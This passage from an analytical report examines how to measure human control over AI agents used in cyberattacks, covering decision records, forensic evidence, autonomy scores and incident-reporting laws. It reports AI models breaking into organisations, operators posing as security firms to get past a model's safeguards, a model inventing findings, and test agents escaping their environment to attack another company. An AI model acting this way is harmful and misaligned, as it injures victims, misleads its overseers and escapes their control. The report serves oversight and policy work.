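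Feng and colleagues classify agents by the user's role instead, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. This scale describes the person's part directly and suits products well. They suggest, for example, that an independent body could issue certificates limiting how autonomously an agent may run. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) also calls the AI model in recent attacks "a participant rather than an advisor", but this describes the model's role, and a person could be working alongside it or not working at all at the time.

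Feng's roles are less informative when one role covers a whole attack. GTG-1002's operators chose the targets, approved the break-ins and at most observed the scanning. The man in the dental chain example was at most an observer when his agent chose the victim and an approver when it removed the records. The best single label for both is probably "approver", even though GTG-1002's operators chose every victim and the man chose none. Assigning a role to each decision would show this difference.

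### The decision record

A decision record combines the two approaches. It describes the person's role, as Feng and colleagues do, but separately for different parts of the task, as Parasuraman and colleagues do. Its rows, however, are decisions that affect who gets hurt and how badly, so it can leave out thousands of routine actions.

The record has six rows:

- **Objective:** what the operation is for, such as spying or extortion.
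- **Target:** which organisation or person to attack.
- **Entry:** whether to break in, and by what route.
- **Spread:** how far to go into other systems, including those of other organisations.
- **Data or damage:** what to copy, change, encrypt or destroy.
- **Stopping:** when to end the operation and what to leave behind.

The first column shows whether a person decided, an agent decided, or a person accepted an agent's proposal. The second shows what information the decision-maker had and where it came from. The third shows how long the decision took or, if known, how much time was available. The last shows whether anyone could still have prevented the effect. If a person approved copying a database after an agent had already copied it, the first column would include the person's approval, but the last would show that it came too late to prevent the copying.

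Anthropic's reports contain enough detail to fill in much of a record for GTG-1002:

| Decision | Who decided | Information | Time | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | People, probably acting for the Chinese state | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Target | People, who entered each organisation | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, by not entering it |
| Entry | Claude proposed, a person approved | Claude's findings, some of them false | 2–10 minutes in one example | Yes for the exploitation, but Claude had already tested its code on the target |
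| Spread | A person approved using stolen logins, Claude worked out where they led | Claude's findings, some of them false | Unknown | Yes before approval, unclear afterwards |
| Data or damage | Claude copied and sorted data, a person chose what to take and keep | Claude's summary | 5–20 minutes in one example | Yes for the final removal, but the first copying came earlier |
| Stopping | Anthropic, which banned the accounts; the operators' plans are unknown | Suspicious activity in Claude Code | About ten days | Over the accounts, but not over access the group already had |

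People took part in each of the first five decisions, which a reader would not guess from the "80 to 90 percent" figure. But in the rows for entry, spread and data, the person relied on Claude for the facts, and in two of those rows Claude had already acted against the victim before the person decided. So "people made the important decisions" and "people had limited control" are both fair descriptions of the operation.

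Six of the 24 cells are completely unknown, and five of those are in the rows for objective and target. This is probably because Anthropic could see how the group used its model but not the discussions that came before that use. If officials had given the group a list of companies, the people typing the names into the scaffold would have had much less choice than the record suggests.

A shorter comparison shows how little of exploit_agent's operation Google's finding covers:

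| Decision | GTG-1002 | exploit_agent | Dental chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | People | Probably a person | The man |
| Target | People | Unknown, perhaps a person's preference for French sites | Agent, within a class the man set |
| Entry | Claude and a person | Framework | Agent |
| Spread | Claude and a person | Unknown | Agent |
| Data or damage | Claude and a person | Unknown | Agent and the man |
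| Stopping | Anthropic, for the accounts | Unknown | The man could have stopped it |

"Without a human in the loop" accurately describes the third row of the exploit_agent column, but a journalist who had to fill in the other five rows would find it hard to use the headline "fully autonomous cyberattack."

### Whether fewer approvals mean less supervision

When an agent runs with automatic approval, no person has to allow each step, but someone may still be watching and interrupt it. An investigator who writes "nobody" in the first column of the record may therefore be wrong. The best data on this come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, in which experienced users relied on automatic approval more than newer users did but also interrupted the agent almost twice as often.

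Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request, while users who have switched approvals off can object only by interrupting. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less, so the two trends together are good evidence that at least some users supervise by interrupting instead of by approving each action.

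They are weaker evidence that the new form is as good, because not all interruptions reflect careful checking. When Anthropic looked at why people interrupted, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Stopping a stalled agent may have nothing to do with whether its actions were safe.

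The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many turns needed an interruption. Suppose an agent works for 1,000 turns and its user interrupts 90 of them, a rate of 9 percent. Sixty of those interruptions happen because the agent is doing something wrong. The user catches 60 percent of the mistakes if the agent goes wrong in 100 turns in total, but only 10 percent if it goes wrong in 600.

People may also intervene less because they have less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success makes it more likely that the agent needed less help than that the staff had become careless.

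Sometimes the agent asks the person to decide. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35 percent of cases, was to let the user choose between approaches. A decision record would attribute that choice to the person, even if the session ran with automatic approval. But the agent decided when to ask, so the person might never have heard about a choice the agent treated as obvious.

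Some of the difference between newer and experienced users could also come from who stays, rather than from what people learn. People who go on to use an agent hundreds of times may have trusted it more from the start than people who gave up after ten sessions. Programmers also risk less by leaving an agent alone, because they can usually undo a bad change to their code. An attacker who fears detection might watch his agent far more closely, or he might stay away from it to leave investigators fewer traces connecting him to it.

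Automatic approval shows only that the agent did not have to wait, so it should not lead an investigator to write "nobody". To tell whether a person was supervising, the investigator would need signs of activity during the run, such as interruptions, new instructions or a screen that someone kept open. If there are none, "unknown" is often the right entry, because a person watching an agent do what they wanted has no reason to intervene.

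### The choice of rows

Six rows will not suit every operation. For example, creating GTG-1002's hidden account for later access was neither entry nor spread, and it did no immediate damage. An analyst could put it under "stopping", since the account was left behind, but could also reasonably put it under "data or damage" or give it its own row. A separate row would help readers notice this decision, which affected the victim and which nobody is known to have approved.

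For exploit_agent, the row for the target may need to be split in two, one for the choice of applications to watch and one for the choice of sites. The framework starts from a security update, so the choice of applications largely determines who can become a victim. A person or a model then has to choose among the sites that run those applications and have not installed the update. The two rows would have different entries if a person chose the applications and the framework chose the sites.

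Information Age describes another case from August 2026, when attackers used AI models to test known flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, and to compile lists of targets. They then attacked hundreds of organisations. A person may have chosen PaperCut, while a model supplied at least part of the list of victims.

Analysts could also choose rows to get the answer they want. A software company that wants to blame the operator could add rows for renting the agent, writing the prompt and paying the bill, all of which a person did. An operator's lawyer could divide the break-in into ten technical choices that the agent made. A percentage of actions has the same weakness, but here the rows are visible, so the other side can object to a particular one.

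The simplest protection is to fix the rows before anyone knows who made which decision. Analysts could add a row later only if the decision could have changed who was harmed, what the harm was or whether it could be undone. Under that rule, they could add a row for creating the hidden account but not for paying the bill. Researchers could test the rule by giving two analysts the same case files and comparing their records.

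### Many agents and one approval

A single record also suits only a single chain of decisions, but operators increasingly run many agents at the same time. If the PaperCut attackers had approved a list of 300 organisations after ten minutes' review, the target row in the campaign's record would show "a person" and "10 minutes", although the attackers had spent an average of two seconds on each victim. An investigator could write a separate record for every victim, but the 300 records would differ mostly in the victim's name.

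A workable compromise is to write one record for each decision that covered a group of victims, note the number of victims, and add separate records for the exceptions. If one of the 300 organisations was a hospital, and an agent asked the operator whether to continue there, the hospital would get its own record.

The number of targets also helps show whether the times in a record are believable. If one person had reviewed both the break-in and the data theft for all 30 of GTG-1002's targets, at the speeds in Anthropic's two examples, the reviews would have taken between 3.5 and 15 hours. One person could easily do that over several weeks. If most of the agents had reported on the same day, the reviewer would have had to hurry, share the work or let some agents wait. Anthropic confirmed only a few successful intrusions, so the actual review time was probably much shorter.

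The first column is harder to fill in when agents approve other agents' proposals. Whoever fills it in should trace the instructions back to a person and describe what that person knew. If she told the supervising agent to approve "any company without good security", she defined a class of victims but did not choose a specific victim.

### What is lost in a single score

Officials and journalists will want to turn a record into one number, because numbers are easier to compare. The obvious method is to give each row a 1 if a person controlled the decision and a 0 if not, then take a weighted average:

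human control = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆h₆) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆)

Here h is the 1 or 0 for each row and w is the row's weight. With equal weights, the score is the number of rows under human control divided by six.

Suppose a woman writes a worm. She chooses its purpose, its first victims, its way in and the damage it does, but after release she can neither control its spread nor stop it. She scores 4/6, or 67 percent. The man in the dental chain example chose the objective, approved the removal of the records and could have shut down his agent at any time, so he scores 3/6, or 50 percent. By this measure, the worm is under more human control than the agent, even though its author cannot stop it.

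The analyst can correct this by giving more weight to stopping, but the result then depends on how much more:

| Weight of stopping | Worm's author | Man with the dental chain |
|---|---|---|
| Same as other rows | 4/6 = 67% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Double | 4/7 = 57% | 4/7 = 57% |
| Triple | 4/8 = 50% | 5/8 = 63% |

None of these weights is obviously correct. A defence ministry worried about uncontrolled spread might prefer the last row of the table. A prosecutor who wants to know who chose the victims would put more weight on the target, which would again favour the worm's author.

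Even when everyone agrees on the weights, averaging loses most of the information in the record. With six rows, each scored 0 or 1 and weighted equally, there are 64 possible records but only seven possible scores. Twenty of those records score 3/6. In one of them, a person chose the objective, the victim and the way in, then left the last three decisions to the agent. Another is the reverse, with the agent making the first three decisions and a person controlling only the last three.

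Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts has a similar trade-off. The score is a sum, so accounts with very different problems can get the same total. That may be acceptable for choosing which accounts to review first, since an analyst can then open the file. Anthropic expects the scaffold to become a better guide to an attacker's risk than what the attacker asks a model to do. A decision record would at least show which choices the scaffold left to the agent.

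Unknown cells are a bigger problem for a score than for the record itself. For exploit_agent, Google's finding shows only that the framework controlled entry. If all six rows count equally, the share of decisions under human control could be anywhere from 0 to 5/6 (83 percent), depending on the other five rows.

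## What investigators can observe about the operator

Many cells in a decision record stay empty because nobody sees a whole operation. The provider of a model sees what the operator asked that model to do, the victim sees what happened on its own network, and the operator's computers may show how he set up the agent. Even with all of this evidence, investigators may not know whether the operator was following what the agent did.

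### The provider's logs

A provider can record the prompts sent to its model, the model's replies and tool calls, and the time of each request. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude. The scaffold ran outside Claude. If an operator approved a break-in by pressing a button in the scaffold, Anthropic's logs might contain only the requests that followed. Anthropic's report mentions several approvals but does not explain how the company identified them.

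Operators can also misrepresent themselves in their prompts. GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, so an investigator who had only the prompts might think a client had authorised the work.

According to Irregular, the intrusion became visible only in the sequence of requests, as the group covered more of each target, confirmed weaknesses, gained deeper access and sorted what it found. An operator who divides the work among several providers splits up that sequence and can also hide his own decisions. For example, he might read one model's list of weaknesses and tell another company's model to exploit the third item. The first provider would have only the list and the second only the instruction, so neither would have a record of him choosing from the list.

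The account holder may not be the operator either. Help Net Security describes a trade in stolen access to AI models, in which attackers break into companies' cloud accounts and underground shops resell the access. In one case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours. Two million requests in a day is about 23 per second, a rate that could come from heavy automation or from 1,000 buyers sharing an account and each sending a request every 43 seconds. A provider therefore has to separate the users of an account before it can infer anything from the account's request rate.

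### The victim's network and the attacker's server

The victim's logs are better evidence of what the agent did. They may show when an intruder entered, which machines he reached and how much data left. They rarely contain the operator's instructions. Irregular notes that the agent's commands can resemble those of a busy engineer on the victim's staff.

Some attack frameworks leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. If the framework is open source, an investigator can read its code to see where it normally requires approval, but the operator may have changed those settings. TechRadar reports that one attacker probed many Asian organisations with a customised version of the open-source framework PentAGI.

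Victims sometimes get the instructions the attacker gave the AI. In the six-hour theft of login details described in Google's September report, the attacker built his agent framework inside a victim's cloud account. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes the prompt, agent instructions and prepared playbooks he used. The attack traffic looked legitimate to outsiders because it came from that victim's addresses. An investigator called in by one of the later targets would have seen the traffic but not the playbooks.

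An attacker's server can provide some of the missing evidence, because it may hold the framework and its settings. On exploit_agent's server, one script removed the remote-control programs that rival attackers had planted. This makes the victim's evidence harder to interpret, because two intruders may have been on the same machine and one may have deleted traces of the other.

The server's contents are weaker evidence of who ran the framework and how. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that the attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the operation's code. If a model wrote those comments, their language may reflect the language of the prompts, but that doesn't prove who typed the prompts. The operator also could have been watching even if a setting let the framework launch exploits without approval.

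exploit_agent also used models that ran locally as well as models in the cloud. A person can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on his own machine. No provider then has a record of the prompts. Unless the operator kept logs, investigators may have only the victim's evidence.

| Decision | Provider's logs | Victim's logs | Attacker's server |
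|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The operator's stated purpose, which may be false | Clues from the data stolen | Notes or instructions |
| Target | Prompts that name a victim | Little beyond the fact of the attack | Target lists, often without an author |
| Entry | Requests before the break-in | Time and route | Exploit code and approval settings |
| Spread | The model's claims about its access | Systems the intruder reached | Stolen logins |
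| Data or damage | Data that passed through the model | Files copied, changed or destroyed | Copies of stolen files |
| Stopping | The last request | Later activity and leftover accounts | Stop controls, if any |

One company sometimes holds more than one of these records. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May 2026 report on Mandiant's investigations for victims, data from Google's Gemini models and separate research. CyberInsider describes a similar mix of sources behind the September report. Google can therefore compare a victim's logs with requests to Gemini, but not with requests to Claude or to a model on the attacker's own machine.

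### What speed and pauses show

Anthropic wrote that the pace of GTG-1002's operation "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The peak rate does rule out a person typing each command. But 3,000 requests at five per second take only ten minutes, and Claude's part of the break-in that Anthropic describes took one to four hours, so the peak rate is poor evidence of what people were doing for the rest of that time.

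A person can still control an agent that acts too fast for anyone to approve each action. Someone may have chosen the target and carefully written the agent's rules beforehand, and someone can watch its progress for signs of trouble without reading every command.

Anthropic also found that Claude received far more data than it wrote, and took this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to review. Claude was plausibly analysing stolen information, but the imbalance doesn't show that it wasn't writing for people, because a person who wants to review a large database would also want a short summary. In Anthropic's own example of a database theft, Claude finished by writing a summary report, which a person then reviewed.

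Pauses are harder to interpret than bursts of activity. A seven-minute gap before a break-in might mean that someone was reading the agent's findings, but the agent might equally have been waiting in a queue or have lost its connection. A scaffold could also have sent the findings to a second model for approval.

An investigator can learn more by comparing pauses at different points in the operation. Suppose queues and failures make an agent pause for more than two minutes after 5 percent of its ordinary steps. The agent also reaches 20 points where it has finished exploring a system and is about to break in. If only queues and failures caused pauses there, it would pause at about one of those points. If it pauses at 18, it was probably waiting for approval.

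That approval may have come from software rather than a person. Delays that grow much longer every night in the operator's time zone would suggest someone who sleeps, since software can answer at any hour. A reply that refers to something outside the agent's report, such as a phone call, would be better evidence of a person. The operator may also have approved all 20 break-ins in advance, so a lack of pauses doesn't show that nobody approved them.

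### False results and human checks

False reports from Claude are another clue to human involvement, because the group had to check Claude's results. Some "critical discoveries" turned out to be public information. According to Irregular, people also had to return to check whether login details worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign.

This makes it more likely that people did real work between the approvals, but it doesn't establish how much. A program could have done some of the checking by trying each login. A provider would also miss any check that an operator made by hand. Suppose Claude reports a working administrator login at 14:05, but the victim's logs show that the attempt failed. At 14:30, while Claude is idle, a login from another address succeeds with a corrected password. Together, the provider's and victim's logs suggest that a person or another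 tool stepped in, which neither could show alone.

Investigators have to test any exploits they find on an attacker's server, because an exploit's presence is evidence that a person or an AI wrote it, but not that it ever broke into anything. After developers patched two flaws in the web programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online, many of them probably AI-generated, and defenders had to check each one.

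### Rating autonomy from behaviour

If investigators can't recover an agent's design, they might try to judge its autonomy from its actions alone. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes a way to do this. Pittman notes that earlier measures depend on a system's goals and capabilities, which an outside observer usually doesn't know.

His method compares the system's sequence of actions with the sequence a person would use for the same behaviour. It counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, a number called the edit distance. A larger distance suggests more autonomy. Suppose a human tester would scan, log in, search and copy, while an unknown intruder scans twice, logs in and copies. Adding a scan and removing the search turns the first sequence into the second, so the distance is 2.

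Pittman converts the result into a score from 0 to 5.9 and matches it to one of five levels. For example, a score below 2 means at least Level 1, and a score of 5 or more means Level 5. The level is a minimum because an observer cannot infer a system's maximum capability. Pittman does not explain how to convert a raw distance into a score, which matters because an intrusion with thousands of commands could differ from the human version in hundreds of places.

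The method also needs a table of equivalent human behaviour, and Pittman assumes that the same instrument recorded both the people and the system. His example is a car turning left, where an observer can measure speed, duration and angle. Hackers, however, have no standard way to explore a company's network, and they already use scripts for much of the work. Investigators would need logs like the victim's that record skilled people attacking similar networks, and these seldom exist.

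Even with them, the calculation would drop some of the best evidence, which is actions that no person would take. Pittman's algorithm ignores any observed action that doesn't appear in the human table. He also warns that biased or deliberately misleading input could distort the result. An attacker might slow an agent down and add typing errors to make it look human. Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework and has not tested it on real systems.

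The deeper problem is that the score depends on the agent's behavior, not the operator's decisions. The two men in the dental chain example could produce identical commands on the victim's network and so get the same score.

### The dispute over evidence for GTG-1002

Outsiders have had trouble checking even Anthropic's account. IBM reports that critics found too little detail in it to understand the attackers' tools and methods. Anthropic's report describes the kinds of tools that the scaffold connected to Claude, such as tools for controlling a browser and analysing code, but it does not list technical traces that other companies could look for, such as network addresses or samples of attack code.

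The criticism is fair, but technical traces would settle only part of the dispute. A bank that found one of the group's addresses in its logs could confirm that the group had tried to break in, but not whether Claude or a person had chosen the command. To check the estimate of 80 to 90 percent, outsiders would need the counting rule and at least a sample of the requests. To check the approvals, they would need the messages just before and after them.

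Anthropic may have had reasons to withhold some of this, since publishing prompts can expose victims' data or help other attackers. It says it notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of its account. Anthropic could probably still publish the counting rule and the totals without endangering anyone.

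Anthropic's wider claims deserve more caution than its description of Claude. Anthropic wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior" across other leading models. That may be true, but GTG-1002's use of Claude is not direct evidence about other models.

### Who gains from misstating involvement

Even complete logs need interpretation, and the people who interpret them often have something to gain. An attacker who sells a hacking tool can charge more if buyers believe it works unattended. If police arrest him, he may prefer to say the agent acted on its own. A spy agency may want investigators to blame an agent's mistake for an intrusion that officials ordered.

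Security vendors have a commercial reason to emphasise autonomy, because fear of AI attacks helps sell defences. Irregular runs simulated attacks for AI developers and other organisations, and Google sells threat intelligence. Victims may also find it less embarrassing to blame a data breach on an unprecedented AI attack than on an old password.

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their model's role. Anthropic's report that Claude did most of an attack advertised the model's ability, which Anthropic argued makes Claude crucial for defence. But the report also revealed that the company's safeguards had failed to prevent the attack. In court, a developer would probably emphasise the operator's decisions, and the operator would probably emphasise the model's.

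The claims may still be true despite these motives, and a statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results is therefore fairly credible, although it could also serve Anthropic's interest by reassuring people who worry about fully autonomous attacks. Agreement between parties with opposing interests is stronger evidence. If a provider's log and a victim's log show the same login at the same second, neither company could easily have invented it alone.

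### The minimum record

Irregular recommends that organisations log their agents' behaviour as sequences of actions, not only as separate requests. That would help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they would also need a record of what people did. A provider or deploying company would have to keep at least:

- the operator's instructions, including standing instructions and later changes, with the account or agent that gave them;
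- each tool call, with its time, its result and a number that links it to the rest of the run;
- each request for approval, with exactly what the approver saw, who or what answered, when, and whether the action had already begun;
- each interruption, change of permissions and attempt to stop the agent, with its effect.

No single company will have all of this. A model provider can usually keep the requests and tool calls that pass through its service, while the company that runs the scaffold can keep the approval screens. They would need a shared run number to match their records. A copy of the log should also go somewhere the operator cannot edit it, or he could add approvals after the fact.

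An approval log need not take much space. If GTG-1002's operators made four to six critical decisions for each of 30 targets, it would have 120 to 180 entries. Full prompts and tool results take far more space and may contain private information. Keeping them only for requests that look dangerous could miss an operation like GTG-1002, whose requests looked harmless one at a time. It would be safer to keep a basic sequence of events for every run, and the full text around approvals and actions on outside systems.

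These records would be most useful for products such as the rented agent in the dental chain example. A criminal who runs a local model can choose not to keep a log, and investigators could not tell from its absence whether he supervised the agent.

### Stating confidence row by row

When a record is incomplete, investigators should state their confidence about each decision separately and name the evidence for it. Google did something close to this in May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the company had "high confidence" that AI helped to build the exploit. This finding about how criminals made one tool can be well founded even if nobody knows who would have chosen the victims.

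Investigators can be fairly sure of each row but much less sure that all the rows are right. If they are 80 percent sure of each of six rows, and any errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent. Errors may well be connected, since a forged log could make several rows wrong at once, so investigators should note which rows depend on the same source.

Investigators should also not treat a lack of evidence that a person decided as evidence that no person did. In the dental chain example, suppose police obtain the deploying company's log but not the man's computer. His instruction names only a region, and the chain's name first appears in the agent's output. The police can be highly confident that the agent proposed the victim and that someone using the man's account approved removing the records. If the account was his alone, they can be moderately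 confident that it was him. If the click came nine seconds after the three-line summary appeared, he had time to read it, but the police don't know whether he did, or whether he was watching while the agent broke in.

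## Human involvement as a trigger for reporting

A company that has to report an intrusion usually gets days to do it, while police may take months to work out who made each decision. If the duty to report depends on human involvement, the company must judge that involvement within those days. Carmakers in the United States already report crashes under a rule that depends on automation. The rule is workable partly because carmakers don't have to establish how much the driver was doing.

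### Crash reports and the 30-second rule

The road-safety agency NHTSA first ordered companies to report these crashes in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads, and the deadline depends on the severity of the crash and the level of the automation:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
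|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Five days |
| Property damage only | No report | Middle of the next month, for damage above $1,000 and some smaller collisions |

The company must also have reason to think that the system was in use. NHTSA counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts.

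A rule that counted only crashes in which the system was still on at impact would miss important cases. NHTSA examined 16 crashes between Teslas and emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. Under such a rule, the manufacturer could have attributed many of these crashes to the human driver, who had almost no time to react.

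The 30-second window also covers some irrelevant crashes. A driver might switch the system off, drive by herself for 25 seconds and then carelessly hit a parked van. The manufacturer would still have to report the crash if it was serious enough. NHTSA estimates that a report takes about two hours to prepare, which is a small burden compared with having to establish who was driving before deciding whether to report.

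A similar rule for intrusions would need a much longer window. Suppose an agent spends a week mapping a company's network and finds a working password, and a person then logs in and copies the files by hand. If the rule covered only the copying, the theft would count as entirely human. A better test would be whether an agent took part at any time between the first scan and the last action on the victim's systems.

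NHTSA reviewed the order in 2026 and left it unchanged. The 2025 version had given companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), filed to extend the reporting programme for three years, explains why. The one-day deadline required companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often did not follow up for several days. Commenters had also warned that hurried reports were more likely to be wrong.

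NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It estimates that companies will need to update only 9 percent of their Level 2 reports and 4 percent of their five-day reports for higher levels. Most of what the agency wants to know about a crash is evidently available within days. That is unlikely to be true of an intrusion, because even identifying the attacker may take weeks.

Even in this favourable setting, NHTSA acknowledges that companies mislabelled systems under earlier versions of the order, reporting Level 2 systems as more highly automated ones and vice versa. These mistakes matter more now, because a wrong label can determine whether a company reports a crash in which a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 version for no longer requiring some reports and for doing little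 about companies that fail to file them.

### Disengagement counts in California

California measured human involvement more directly. From 2014, it required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often the safety driver took over. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe driving required it.

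Journalists and investors divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and ranked companies by the result. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the disengagement reports were not designed for this. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in self-driving cars, called such comparisons "worse than meaningless" in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*. He pointed out that a company could improve its figures by driving easy motorway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere.

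The count also depends on how cautious the drivers are. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that people initiated an average of 86 percent of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 2023, in some cases only as a precaution. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical software. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 50 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, and they take over ten times. The first company reports 2,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 10,000, so the company that takes more risks appears to perform better.

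This happened at Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company. In the HackerNoon article *Why miles per disengagement misses the point as an autonomous vehicle success*, the company recounts that managers displayed its miles per disengagement on a large status board and told staff that investors cared about the figure. It improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode in the truck and found that its faults remained. The safety driver, thinking he was helping the company, had stopped taking over unless the truck threatened other traffic.

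California dropped the disengagement count when it updated its rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026). The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the count "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report hard braking, driverless vehicles that get stuck, and failures that prevent the system from doing its share of the driving. According to the department's February announcement, the proposed braking measure would count only events above a fixed deceleration on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.

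A sensor can measure braking without anyone judging whether the driver was too cautious. Companies can still respond to the new measure in unhelpful ways, such as by tuning a car to brake just below the threshold even when harder braking would be safer.

A law that required companies to count human interventions in agents' work would repeat California's mistake. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted the agent almost twice as often as new users, which may well reflect closer supervision. A security-testing firm could improve its figures by telling its staff to leave the agent alone if regulators treated interruptions as failures, or to interrupt it for no reason if regulators treated them as evidence of human control.

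### California's SB 53

Some AI laws already refer to human involvement. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
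- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The definition of catastrophic risk includes a condition about human involvement. It covers a model materially contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

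The words about oversight therefore narrow a reporting duty that is already very narrow. WannaCry, which caused about $1 billion of damage, would be a borderline case on harm alone. If a criminal used a model for an attack that caused $2 billion of damage but seriously reviewed each break-in, the developer could argue that it had no catastrophic risk to report, even though the same attack by an unattended agent would qualify. This is a strange result for a state that wants to know about dangerous uses of AI, especially since the law's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the risks from malicious use.

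The law does not define "meaningful" or specify whose oversight counts. In the dental chain example, an analyst at the software company looked at an alert for a minute and let the account continue. Her review might count as oversight, even though the operator was ignoring his agent. Any one of oversight, intervention or supervision also appears to be enough to exclude an attack from the definition. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could use any of these points to argue that the attack was not covered.

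A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form does not have to include a separate entry for human involvement, so officials might learn about the operator's role only if the developer cites it as a reason the incident qualifies.

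California also keeps these reports out of its public records. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a later section that requires a yearly report with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes most of the information in its crash reports. Secrecy may encourage developers to report embarrassing incidents, but outsiders can't check whether one company calls "supervised" what another calls "autonomous".

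The Hugging Face breach shows how much the law leaves out. OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and attacked another company, but there were no reports of injuries or of damage near $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could apply. The agents defeated a control when they broke out of the test environment, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a deceptive technique against the developer. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty under California's law or similar ones in New York and Illinois.

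### New York, the European Union and critical infrastructure

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, so human involvement probably matters in the same limited way. Because the deadline is shorter than California's, developers have much less time to establish how far humans were involved.

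The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a broader test. A developer must report a serious incident if its model contributed directly or indirectly, or if the developer reasonably suspects that it did, whether or not a person approved the attack. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code sets a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

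CIRCIA, the American law on critical infrastructure passed in 2022, puts the duty to report on victims. It requires organisations in sectors such as energy and health care to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These deadlines are not binding until the cybersecurity agency CISA issues its final rule. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026, so organisations should check whether it is in force. The proposed rule defines a substantial incident by its effects and, in some cases, by the route the intruder used, regardless of how much humans were involved.

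| Law or standard | Who reports | Main trigger | Does human involvement matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Carmakers and fleet operators | A crash soon after use of the system | No, only the system's level and use |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Very severe harm, or certain failures of control | Yes, for harm from cyberattacks |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Probably as in SB 53 |
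| EU code | Developers that sign it | Serious harm or a breach involving the model | No |
| CIRCIA | Victims in critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | No |

### Five triggers and four cases

Legislators could choose a more direct trigger than any of these. The table applies five possible triggers to GTG-1002, the breach of Mexican government agencies, exploit_agent and the Hugging Face breach. It uses what investigators eventually learned, which makes the triggers look more workable than they would be in practice, because a company would have to decide with much less information.

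| Trigger | GTG-1002 | Mexican breach | exploit_agent | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI performed at least 80 percent of the actions | Yes, by Anthropic's estimate | Yes, 83 percent by one count | Probably | Probably |
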